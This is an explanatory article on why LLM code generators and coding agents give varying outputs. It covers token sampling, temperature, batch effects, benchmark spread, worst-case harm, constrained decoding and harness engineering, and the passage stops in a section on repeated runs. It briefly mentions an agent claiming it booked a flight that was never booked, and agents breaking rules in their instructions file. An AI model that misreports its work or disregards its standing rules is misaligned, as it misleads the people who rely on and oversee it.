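# Evaluating nondeterministic code generators by output distribution and worst-case performance

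## What a code generator's output distribution is

Large language models are neural networks that predict text, including source code, so they can write programs. A developer describes a task in English and gets back code that should carry it out. Products of this kind range from chat assistants that give a single reply to coding agents that read a project's files, run commands and revise their own work. Most of them can return two different programs for the same request, and one may work while the other fails. Compilers and other older programming tools usually return the same output for the same input.

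A developer who has seen one of those programs therefore knows little about the generator behind it. Describing the generator requires its output distribution, which gives the probability of each possible program or result it could produce for a task in a fixed setup. Engineers can try to shift those probabilities, and they also have to decide whether to judge the generator by its usual results or by its rare bad ones.

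### From next-token probabilities to whole programs

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Ordinary software outside the model then picks one token at random according to those probabilities (settings such as temperature control how random the pick is), appends it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the software picks a special end-of-text token.

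The probability of a whole program is the product of the probabilities of all these picks. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, write out this product for any text. For a task description t and a program of n tokens x₁ … xₙ it is

P(x₁ … xₙ | t) = P(x₁ | t) × P(x₂ | x₁, t) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁, t) × P(end | x₁ … xₙ, t)

where the vertical bar means "given". The last factor is the chance of stopping at that point, since a program that goes on for another line is a different text. Computing the product for one program takes n + 1 queries to the model, and nobody has to list all the other programs first.

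Suppose a booking website needs a Python function that turns text such as 2026-03-09 into a date and rejects anything that isn't a real date. A real model could produce an enormous number of different outputs for this task. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses invented numbers and assumes that only five outputs have any probability.

| Program | How it works | Probability | What happens when it runs |
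|---|---|---|---|
| A | Splits the text at the hyphens and builds a date from the three numbers | 0.44 | Correct and fast |
| B | Hands the text to Python's built-in date parser | 0.38 | Correct and fast |
| C | Counts forward day by day from 1 January of the year 1 until a day matches the text | 0.10 | Correct but slow: about 740,000 steps for a date in 2026 |
| D | Splits the text at the hyphens and checks the day against a table that gives February 28 days | 0.06 | Rejects 29 February |
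| E | Pastes the text into a command for the operating system | 0.02 | Correct on ordinary dates, but also runs any command that a visitor types into the date field |

Three branching points generate the whole table. Suppose the first token of the function body is "year" with probability 0.50, "return" with 0.40 and "day" with 0.10. The token "day" leads to program C. After "return", the next token is "date" with probability 0.95, which leads to B, a harmless one-line function (0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38). With probability 0.05, it is instead the name of a function that runs system commands, which leads to E and a security hole (0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02). Programs A and D both start with "year" and share their first line. They differ at the second line, with probabilities 0.88 and 0.12, which gives 0.44 and 0.06. Every other token is certain in this toy version.

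*Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (Garg, Israel and colleagues, 2026) gives an even smaller example. The prompt asks for a function that adds the smallest positive even number and the smallest prime, and the model answers "return 0 + 2". Replacing the 0 with a 2 changes the result from 2 to the correct 4.

Their formal definition extends the distribution from texts to what the programs do. The steps are to sample a sequence of tokens, parse it as a program, and execute it. If the program uses no randomness and runs in the same conditions each time, only the sampling step is random, because each text always leads to the same result. The probability of a result is then the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that lead to it. Each fresh request to the model is an independent draw from this distribution.

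### Different texts, same behaviour

Programs A and B look nothing alike, but they do the same thing with any text made of four digits, two digits and two digits, separated by hyphens. A user of the website could not tell them apart. Chan and Cotterell distinguish an implementation, which is a piece of source code, from a program, which is a mapping from inputs to outputs that many implementations can share. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) uses the term "program aliasing" for the way a model's probability splits among implementations that behave identically.

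*Towards a Probabilistic Framework for Analyzing and Improving LLM-Enabled Software* (2025) treats the probability of a meaning as the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it. For the date task, "correct and fast" has probability 0.44 + 0.38 = 0.82, although no single text has a probability as high as 0.5. The generator therefore looks fairly steady in behaviour but quite erratic in text. For that reason, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured both kinds of difference in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*. They requested five programs per task and compared their text, syntactic structure and test outputs.

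Behaviour is harder to compare than text because no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they agree on every input. In practice, researchers run the programs on a finite list of inputs. In *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), each sampled program runs on the same inputs, and the list of its outputs, with crashes labelled by error type, forms its execution signature. Programs with identical signatures go into one group, and the group's share of the sample estimates the probability of that behaviour. If 41 of 50 sampled date functions land in one group, the estimate is 0.82.

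How the programs are grouped depends on the inputs on the list and on the time limit. Without a limit, the slow program C has the same signature as A and B. Chan and Cotterell set a limit and record an error when a program exceeds it, which would put C in its own group. Program E is in the same group as A and B unless an input contains a hidden command. The text 2026-3-9 would separate A and B, because A accepts it and Python's built-in parser rejects it. The task description doesn't specify whether that text is valid.

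Program D is harder to assess because it involves two probabilities: the chance of drawing D, which is 0.06, and the chance that a given input exposes its bug. Since 29 February is one day in 1,461, a list of 100 random dates misses it about 93% of the time. Multiplying 0.06 by 1/1,461 gives the chance that a newly drawn program fails on a random date, about 4 in 100,000. That figure applies only before the draw, because once the website has adopted D, the function will reject 29 February every time.

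### Coding agents

A single sample from a coding agent, a language model that works on code in a loop, consists of more than one text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the software executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, possibly for hundreds of calls, until the model replies without requesting a tool call.

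So the sequence alternates between model outputs m₁, m₂, … and tool results r₁, r₂, …, and its probability is again a product:

P(m₁ | t) × P(r₁ | t, m₁) × P(m₂ | t, m₁, r₁) × …

The factors for the tool results often equal 1, since listing the same folder twice gives the same list. They fall below 1 when a network request can time out or a test passes only sometimes. Either way, each result changes the probabilities of everything the model writes afterwards. Suppose an agent with the date task searches the project first in 70% of attempts, finds a well-tested date function there and succeeds with probability 0.98. In the other 30% it writes a function from scratch and succeeds with probability 0.82. Overall it succeeds with probability 0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.82 = 0.932, and much of the variation comes from the early choice of whether to search the project.

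For an agent, the result that matters is usually the final state of the project. Bolin notes that the main output is often the code edited on the user's machine rather than the closing message. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, the full record of an attempt, from the outcome, the final state of the environment. For example, an agent may report that it booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. Two transcripts can also differ in every step and end in the same code, much as programs A and B differ in text but behave alike.

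The harness is everything around the model that affects its work: instructions, tools, context, permissions, checks and retry rules. In Codex, the harness adds information to the prompt, including the tool definitions, which folders the agent may write to, and the current working directory. When a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, and later outputs depend on that version. An output distribution therefore belongs to a model and a harness together. *Agent Harness Engineering* (2026) similarly defines a coding agent as the model plus everything built around it.

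### Runs, success, severity and the tail

A run is one complete attempt at a task, or one draw from the output distribution. For a single-prompt generator, a run is one generated program, and for an agent, it is the whole loop up to the final message. Anthropic calls a run a "trial".

The task success probability, written p, is the chance that one run solves a given task. Its value depends on what counts as solving the task. For the date function, p is 0.82 if the program must be correct, fast and safe, but 0.92 if speed doesn't matter, because program C then counts as well. Since p can't be observed directly, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) estimates it by running each task K times and taking the share of successes. Each task has its own p, and the standard summary measures pass@k and pass^k combine these values over a set of tasks.

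Severity is how much harm or repair cost a failure causes, as distinct from how often it occurs. brooker.co.za's *It’s time to be right* (2026) places software defects on exactly these two axes, frequency and seriousness. For the date task, let program C cost one hour of repair, D eight hours and E four hundred, because somebody has to find out what an intruder did with the server. The output distribution over programs then becomes a distribution over losses:

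- no loss, with probability 0.82
- 1 hour, with probability 0.10
- 8 hours, with probability 0.06
- 400 hours, with probability 0.02

The tail is the rare, bad end of such a distribution. Evaluators choose how much of it to include, and they need to state their choice. On the date task, the worst 2% of runs all produced program E, while the worst 8% produced either D or E.

### Three meanings of "worst case"

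A code generator's "worst case" can mean quite different things. One is the worst result over repeated runs of a single task. Program E has a 2% chance of appearing in one run, so the chance of it appearing at least once in 50 runs is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Because the worst result tends to get worse with more runs, a definition of the worst case needs to specify a number of runs or a share of results, such as the worst 1%. The worst program with any nonzero probability is not a very useful standard, because language models generally give almost every token a small probability, and unless the software cuts off the unlikely ones, that program is absurd.

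A second meaning concerns results across tasks, or across wordings of one task. The same generator might have p = 0.82 for dates and p = 0.35 for time zones, making time zones its worst case. Rabanser and colleagues compare an agent's accuracy on the original instructions with its accuracy on paraphrases, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription". These differences can arise without randomness between runs, since a generator that always returned the same program for a given prompt could still fail on one phrasing and succeed on another.

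The worst case can also be defined by size of harm. If the task demands speed and safety, programs C and E both fail and get the same pass/fail score, but only one of them lets strangers run commands on the server. Rabanser and colleagues measure severity only among the tasks on which an agent broke a rule, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high harm, and they report how often rules are broken separately. They exclude both figures from their overall reliability score because, they argue, safety violations are a "tail phenomenon" that an average would hide.

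### Repairing one draw and changing the distribution

Suppose a developer requests the date function, gets program D, notices the problem with 29 February and corrects the table. The website now has a working function, but the generator is unchanged. The next person who makes the same request will still get D with probability 0.06 and E with probability 0.02.

The developer could instead add a sentence to the instructions saying to use the built-in parser for dates. This changes t in every factor of the product, so it can shift the probability of every later program. The new distribution might put 0.10 on A, 0.88 on B, 0.01 on C, 0.008 on D and 0.002 on E. These numbers are also invented, but they show a typical pattern in which the bad programs become rarer without disappearing. The new sentence also goes into prompts for other tasks, where it may help, do nothing or do damage. *Harness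 engineering for coding agent users* describes the aim of such guidance as better odds of a good result on the first attempt. *The emerging harness engineering* credits the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto with the rule that each mistake by an agent should prompt a lasting change to the setup.

Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes a parallel in programs that play the board game Azul. One developer saw their program make a terrible move and had a coding agent add fixes that stopped it, but other bad moves with the same underlying cause remained. Luu's own program kept opening in the second column, so he changed the games it learned from by swapping columns partway through, and its play then improved more generally.

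With coding agents, the two kinds of repair can overlap. A corrected date function stays in the project and becomes part of the setup for the next draw, so a later run may read it and copy its approach.

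## Where the variation comes from, and why repeatable output is not enough

In the date example, all the variation comes from the random choice of tokens. Real systems also vary because model servers round numbers slightly differently from one request to the next, tools run at different speeds, and providers replace a model without changing its name. These sources remain even if a developer switches off the random choice.

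### Random choice of tokens and temperature

A language model first computes a score, or logit, for every token. Software then turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens. At T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. A T below 1 shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones, and a T above 1 does the reverse. The formula is equivalent to raising each of the model's T = 1 probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

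For the first token of the date function, the probabilities were 0.50 for "year", 0.40 for "return" and 0.10 for "day". At T = 0.5, these are squared and rescaled to about 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. The same adjustment applies at every later branching point, so the probability of program E, which has the security hole, falls from 0.02 to about 0.001. At T = 2, it rises to about 0.07.

The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so at that setting software always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. On the date task, this leads to "year" and then to program A. In theory, every run returns the same program.

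Early experiments with ChatGPT showed that, in practice, its output still varied at temperature 0. Ouyang and colleagues generated five programs for each of 829 tasks from three collections, then measured the share of tasks with no test on which all five programs gave the same output. At temperature 1, the share was 75.76% in CodeContests, 51.00% in APPS and 47.56% in HumanEval. At temperature 0, it fell to 43.64%, 27.40% and 18.29%. The measure is strict, because one differing program is enough to break agreement on a test, and the models are now old. But the more consistent programs were no more correct on CodeContests, where the average test pass rate was 0.15 at temperature 0 and 0.16 at temperature 1.

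When the researchers asked for five programs in a single request at temperature 0, the programs almost always agreed. Programs from five separate requests often disagreed, which suggests that the cause was something that changed between requests.

### Rounding and batch size

Computers store most fractional numbers with a limited number of digits. With three digits, for example, 1230 + 23.4 comes out as 1250 instead of 1253.4. The order of additions can therefore change a sum. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model performs an enormous number of additions for each token.

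*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 Thinking Machines Lab article by Horace He, attributes the variation to the way servers batch requests. Servers process requests from many users together, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. The same request can therefore go through a different order of additions at a busy moment than at a quiet one, and the user can neither see nor control this. Engineers often blamed parallel hardware, on the theory that calculations finish in an unpredictable order. He rejects that explanation because repeating the same matrix multiplication on a graphics processor (GPU) gives identical results every time.

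Usually the difference is too small to matter. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where it would matter. A model is completing a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and a third ingredient, and it gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A tiny rounding difference can make "butter" the more probable word, and the model then continues from a different text.

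He sent the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to a large open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) at temperature 0. The model returned 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The remedy is batch-invariant inference. He rewrote the GPU routines involved so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers became identical. This makes inference slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the standard software, 55 seconds on the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, a program for running models on servers, now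 offers deterministic inference built on this work.

The guarantee holds for an identical prompt on the same hardware and software. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of GPUs can also alter greedy output. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering.

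### Tools, timing and model updates

An agent's tool results can vary because of timing alone. Suppose a test suite takes 110 seconds on an idle machine and the harness stops it after 120. On a busy machine, the agent may receive a timeout message instead of a report that all tests passed. Batch-invariant inference can't prevent this variation, because the model receives a different input.

How much the tools contribute depends on the task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that trains a model to predict flight delays. They scored each result by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Running a finished program again changed its score by only about 0.0002, while the standard deviation between agent runs was 0.0107. So nearly all of the spread came from the agents writing different programs,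 and very little came from randomness in training.

A model update replaces the distribution that repeated sampling draws from. A provider can put a new version behind an old name, so a developer's estimate of p = 0.82 from 50 runs in March may not hold in April. Joshi and colleagues note that OpenAI warns users about changes in output over time and supplies a system fingerprint that helps to detect them. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed their agent versions and model names, but they had no control over the builds, load or routing behind the hosted models.

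### How much coding agents vary

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report the largest measurement of these effects in coding agents. They used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses unit tests to check an agent's fixes for 500 real problem reports from software projects. They combined three open-weight models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved and the standard deviation between the ten passes through the benchmark.

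| Model and harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The gap between the best and worst pass within a combination ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For instance, Devstral-2 on nano-agent at temperature 0 scored between 60.6% and 66.6%. Temperature 0 didn't reduce the spread for any combination, and it lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points on one harness and 15 on the other. A team that reported a single pass could easily mistake a three-point difference due to chance for an improvement.

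Bjarnason and colleagues also compared pairs of runs to find the first token where they differed. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0, in both cases within the first 1% of the run. In one pair at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to change how Django, a web framework, handles pages of results. The two runs matched for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run went straight to a guessed file and inserted its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

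That pair is a vivid example, but an early difference in wording doesn't have to affect the result, as programs A and B showed. The token positions show where runs diverge, but not how often the divergence determines whether a run succeeds.

Total scores also conceal a lot of variation in individual tasks. If N tasks vary independently and task i has success probability pᵢ, the standard deviation of a single-run score is

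√(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / N

*WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, compared two sets of first attempts at temperature 0 and found that 113 of 980 tasks switched between pass and fail. If a task passes with probability p, two runs disagree on it with probability 2p(1 − p), so p(1 − p) averages about 0.058. If tasks vary independently, the overall pass rate then has a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. The true figure is probably higher because the switches clustered, with one project's pass rate falling from 30% to 0%. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the model GLM-5.1 five times, and its overall score had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 100, yet 16 of the 32 test scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others.

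Repeated runs of newer commercial models are scarcer, and many show fairly steady total scores. In *EvoWeb* (2026), agents carried out ten successive requests on each of 32 web applications. Over three full repetitions, the standard deviation of the grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, though three repetitions give only rough estimates. *GPUPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of physics simulations, reports scores of 64% to 66% on its main speed measure over three runs of an Opus agent, and 38% to 42% over three runs of a GPT agent.

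Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, ran seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, five times on each of 100 tasks. On 80 of them, no model earned full marks in all five runs. But they had chosen the tasks for their difficulty, so the 80 include both tasks that models fully solved only some of the time and tasks they couldn't fully solve at all. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the range of 2.2 to 6.0 points isn't universal and that a team needs to measure the spread of its own system.

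### Longer tasks and inconsistent errors

An agent can fail the same way every time, or fail differently from run to run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two with a standard decomposition:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average result and the correct one, and variance is the spread of results around their average. For SWE-bench, each run was recorded as a list with a one for every unit test it passed and a zero for every test it failed, then compared with the correct result, a list of all ones.

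With a single test and success probability p, the error is 1 − p, bias² is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). The variance share of the error is therefore p. At p = 0.82, the error is 0.18, of which 0.032 is bias² and 0.148 is variance. For a task with several tests, the variance share is the chance that a fresh run would pass a test that one run has failed.

Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, and found that the variance share rose with longer reasoning or more actions. Harder tasks take longer, which could explain the pattern, so they also split each task's runs at the median length. The longer half still had a higher variance share, although its average score was about the same. Larger models were more consistent in their errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were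 equally or less consistent, though this trend is noisy.

This is partly good news for developers, because a retry might fix a failure that doesn't occur on every run. The result doesn't show that length causes the inconsistency, since a run may become long after it has gone wrong. The models also date from the summer of 2025. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to their number and left the bias unchanged, but that experiment used multiple-choice questions, and averaging can't restore a database that an agent has deleted.

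### The comparison with compilers

Some people expect programmers to stop reading the code that language models write, just as they rarely read the machine code that compilers produce. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* argues that this analogy fails because compilers are deterministic and preserve the meaning of the source program, while language models have neither property. *Nondeterminism's not the problem* agrees that models aren't compilers but disputes that nondeterminism is the reason. In its example, a compiler chooses processor registers at random, so each build differs, but every build still does what the source code specifies. Prompts lack the defined semantics of programming languages, the rules that fix what each program does, so a deterministic model would make the same kinds of mistakes.

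A generator can be perfectly repeatable and always wrong. Suppose that after "year" the model gave probability 0.88 to the line that leads to program D and 0.12 to the line that leads to A. On a batch-invariant server at temperature 0, every user would receive D, which rejects 29 February, so p would be 0. *SWE-NFI* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve qualities of code other than its functionality, reports a similar case in which one agent based on GPT-4.1 had a total improvement score of exactly 0.0 in all five runs.

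So determinism can't be what makes a compiler trustworthy, but *Nondeterminism's not the problem* goes too far in calling it "completely irrelevant". With the generator that always returns D, one test of 29 February exposes the bug for every later user with the same prompt. With the original distribution, a good result is much weaker evidence about the next draw. A language specification covers programs that nobody has written yet, but determinism stops helping when somebody rewords the prompt, because the new wording may lead to another program that nobody has tested.

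The argument from semantics also has a gap, because vagueness doesn't explain Program D's failure. The date task asked for a function that rejects anything that isn't a real date, and 29 February 2028 is a real date, so Program D breaks a clear requirement. A compiler is designed to preserve the defined meaning of its input, while the model has no such design even when the prompt is clear. *Nondeterminism's not the problem* concedes this when it suggests that a precise prompt language would still need an external tool to check the output.

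Trail of Bits emphasizes determinism, but one of its own examples suggests that consistent output is not enough. Three models translated a C function that adds 1 to an integer, and all three produced the same Python function. Adding 1 to the largest allowed integer has no defined result in C, while Python returns a larger number. Whether the translation is correct depends on what the original programmer expected at that limit, which can't be determined from the C code.

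### Rare behaviour in deterministic tests

Joshi and colleagues go further and argue that deterministic evaluation is misleading, partly because it underestimates the risk of rare, dangerous outputs. The date task shows how this could happen. An evaluator who tests at temperature 0 sees program A every time and finds no security hole. If the website uses temperature 1, its outputs follow a different distribution, and 2% of its runs produce program E, which has one.

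If the website also runs at temperature 0 on a batch-invariant server, the objection is much weaker for that one prompt, because E doesn't appear. Other prompts may still produce failures, and repeating the first one won't reveal them. Greedy decoding can also overstate the failure rate. If D had been the most probable choice, a test at temperature 0 would have shown a 100% failure rate for a generator that sometimes succeeds at temperature 1.

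On ordinary servers, even temperature 0 produces rare outcomes. "New York City" appeared in 8 of He's 1,000 answers. An evaluator who sends one request at a time to an idle server may never see such an answer, because the batch size stays constant, while customers on a busy server do. Deterministic inference is still very useful for reproducing a bug or checking that a software change has altered nothing. But to estimate how often a bad program will reach users, the evaluator has to draw runs under the temperature, harness and server load that the users will have.

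## Changing the distribution before code is written

A developer can change the output distribution before the generator writes any code, for instance by rewording the instructions, adding tools, restricting permissions or training the model further. Most of these changes are soft constraints, which lower the probability of a bad result. Only hard constraints, which make a particular bad result impossible, limit the worst case.

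### Making a bad result rare or impossible

In the date example, one added sentence about Python's built-in parser cut the probability of program E, which has the security hole, from 0.02 to 0.002. With the repair times given earlier, the average loss per run falls from 8.58 hours to about 0.87. But the worst result still takes 400 hours to repair, and E has about an 86% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 runs.

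Suppose the developer leaves the instructions unchanged but runs the website under an account that has no permission to start other programs. E still appears in 2% of runs, but a command typed into the date field now fails, and the repair takes perhaps 8 hours. The average loss is then 0.74 hours, close to the average with the extra sentence, and E can no longer cause a 400-hour loss.

A sandbox works similarly. It is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses a process can reach. It protects only what lies outside it, so a sandbox around a coding agent protects the developer's machine from the agent but does not protect a website that later runs program E.

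A hard constraint also covers only the outcome it blocks. The restricted account doesn't stop program D from rejecting 29 February. Its protection also depends on the operating system enforcing the restriction correctly. An instruction such as "never run system commands" is still a soft constraint, however strongly the developer words it, because the model can still assign some probability to the forbidden tokens.

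### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding enforces a formal rule on the program text by checking each token as the model samples it. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for TypeScript, whose compiler rejects programs that mix up types of data, such as numbers and text. After each token, a checker determines whether the unfinished program could still become a valid one. If it couldn't, the software discards the token and tries another.

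For the date function, a rule could forbid every call that runs a system command. The token "date" is then certain to follow "return", so program E disappears and all of its probability goes to B, which rises from 0.38 to 0.40. If the developer had instead discarded finished copies of E and drawn again, the four remaining programs would have shared E's probability in proportion to their own, giving 0.449, 0.388, 0.102 and 0.061 for A to D.

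The distortion is tiny here, but it grows if the rule is too strict. If the checker also rejected the built-in date parser, the model would still write "return" in 40% of runs, but the software would then force it to finish the line with text to which the model had assigned a very low probability.

The TypeScript checker that Biagiola and colleagues tested has this problem, because it rejects several valid features of the language, including imports and user-defined types. They ran six models ten times at each of three temperatures on 159 short programming tasks. Unconstrained decoding solved more tasks for every model at every temperature, although two of the differences weren't statistically significant. At temperature 0.1, for example, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% without the constraint and 72.3% with it. Constrained runs often reached their time or token limit, which unconstrained runs almost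 never did.

The same researchers then varied how complete a syntax checker was. A checker that accepted every valid program improved correctness by 2.5% for a model with 32 billion parameters and by up to 54% for one with 2 billion. Incomplete checkers reduced correctness by as much as 97%. These models are small by current standards, and the pattern suggests stronger models gain less.

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) introduced the TypeScript method and reported clear gains for models of similar sizes. The method guarantees a well-typed program only if generation terminates, and most of the failures that Biagiola and colleagues found were runs that didn't finish. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025), on generating scripts for a video game, also reports runs that never end and programs of lower quality. The trade can still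 be worthwhile, because a timeout is obvious and usually does less harm than a bug that reaches users.

### Instructions, context and tools

Changing the instructions and examples in a prompt is the easiest way to control the generated code, but among the least predictable. In *Dynamic Stability of LLM-Generated Code*, Rajput, Bonkoungou and colleagues (2025) removed the sample inputs and outputs from prompts for a range of models. Most models then solved fewer problems, but the change had no consistent effect on how much the run-time behaviour of correct programs varied.

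Agents can stop following even a clear instruction during a long run. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes agents that often broke rules in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents. He added a note telling them to reread the file whenever the harness had shortened the conversation. Violations fell from about one every few days of agent work to about one every 100 days. He suspects the note may have been a placebo, since he never ran a comparison.

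Context and tools change the model's input before each choice. In the earlier example, the agent succeeded more often when it searched the project first. If the harness runs the search and adds the result to every prompt, the overall success probability could rise from 0.932 to 0.98. This assumes the search caused the difference, and the gain would be smaller if the agent tended to search only on easier attempts.

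### Harness engineering

Engineers call the systematic version of this work harness engineering. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) is OpenAI's own account of a team that built an internal product without writing any code by hand. Over five months, three engineers, later seven, directed Codex agents that produced about a million lines of code. When an agent failed, the engineers looked for a missing tool, document or check and had Codex add it to the project.

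The team first tried one large AGENTS.md file. It crowded the task out of the prompt, went out of date and was hard to check automatically. They replaced it with a file of roughly 100 lines that points to more detailed documents elsewhere in the project. They also moved knowledge from chat threads into project files, where Codex could read it. They gave Codex access to a browser and to the application's logs and performance data so that it could check its own work.

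When written guidance proved too weak, the team turned the rule into code. Each part of the product has a fixed order of layers, from data types to the user interface, and code may depend on other layers in only one direction. Custom linters, which are programs that scan source code for forbidden patterns, enforce this order. Their error messages add instructions for fixing the problem to the agent's context. If a linter failure blocks a change from entering the project, the rule becomes a hard constraint on that one property, though agents may still write the forbidden pattern in their drafts.

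The product's existing code also influenced new code, because Codex copied its patterns, including poor ones. For a while, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They later wrote down general principles and scheduled agents to look for violations and propose corrections.

Lopopolo estimates that the project took a tenth of the time manual coding would have needed. That estimate comes from the company that sells Codex, and the account includes no comparison team or defect rates. The account does show that such a workflow can sustain a product with hundreds of internal users. Lopopolo cautions that the results may not carry over to projects without a similar investment, and that nobody knows how the code will hold up over years.

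Birgitta Böckeler's *Harness engineering for coding agent users* divides these measures into guides and sensors. Guides, such as AGENTS.md, steer the agent before it acts. Sensors, such as linters and reviews, check what the agent has done and help it correct mistakes. An agent with only sensors keeps making the same errors, but without sensors the team never learns whether its guides work.

Guides and sensors can each be computational or inferential. Computational ones are ordinary programs, which are fast and reliable. Inferential ones use a language model, for example to review code, so they can assess meaning, but their own output varies too. In Böckeler's experience, computational sensors reliably catch structural problems such as duplicated code. Neither type reliably catches a misunderstood instruction or a wrong diagnosis of a bug, so these failures remain in the output distribution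 even when no sensor reports a problem.

### An automated search for a better harness

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, had agents do the harness engineering. They tested the method on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out through a command line. The model, GPT-5.4, stayed the same throughout, and the starting harness had a single tool for running commands. Each round went as follows:

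1. A coding agent attempts every task twice.
2. A second agent reads the records and reports why attempts failed or succeeded.
3. A third agent edits the harness and lists the tasks that each edit should fix and those it might break.
4. The next round's results test these predictions, and the software reverts edits that didn't work.

The third agent could write only to the harness files, so it could not disable the grader, switch to a better model or raise the model's reasoning budget.

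After ten rounds, pass@1, the average task success probability, rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. OpenAI's own Codex harness scored 71.9% with the same model. To find out which parts mattered, the researchers transferred each one separately to the starting harness. The long-term memory alone added 5.6 percentage points, the tools 3.3, and the middleware (code that intervenes between steps of the loop) 2.2. The new system prompt lowered the score by 2.3 points. The three gains sum to 11.1 points, but the full harness gained only 7.3, partly because several components made the agent repeat the same final checks.

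These figures come from a single campaign with two runs per task. The overall gain is 13 more successes in 178 runs, and the loss from the system prompt equals two tasks out of 89, which could easily be chance. The final configuration was also the best of ten rounds, and picking the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate the improvement. Tests outside the campaign make the result more credible. The finished harness raised scores in all five other model configurations, by 2.3 to 10.1 points. On SWE-bench Verified it gained only 0.4 points, although it used 12% fewer tokens.

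The editing agent was much worse at predicting damage than improvement. It foresaw 51.4% of the tasks its edits fixed, but only 11.1% of those that later broke. Of the tasks it flagged as at risk, 11.8% broke, about twice the rate for random guesses. So the average can rise even when the new harness does worse on some tasks, and the agent's own list of risks is a poor guide to which ones.

### Caveman mode and the need for many runs

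A developer who changes a harness usually tries the change once or twice and keeps it if the result looks good. Luu tested this habit on "caveman mode", an add-on that makes an agent write very tersely and is advertised as cutting token use by 65% or more. Luu had GPT-5.5 speed up a piece of code with and without the add-on and tracked the average speedup as the runs accumulated, with 1.0 meaning no change.

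| Runs with each setup | Speedup, caveman | Speedup, standard | Cost per run, caveman | Cost per run, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.027 | 0.987 | $12.10 | $23.10 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | $12.45 | $40.38 |
| 50 | 1.03 | 1.01 | $17.97 | $24.21 |

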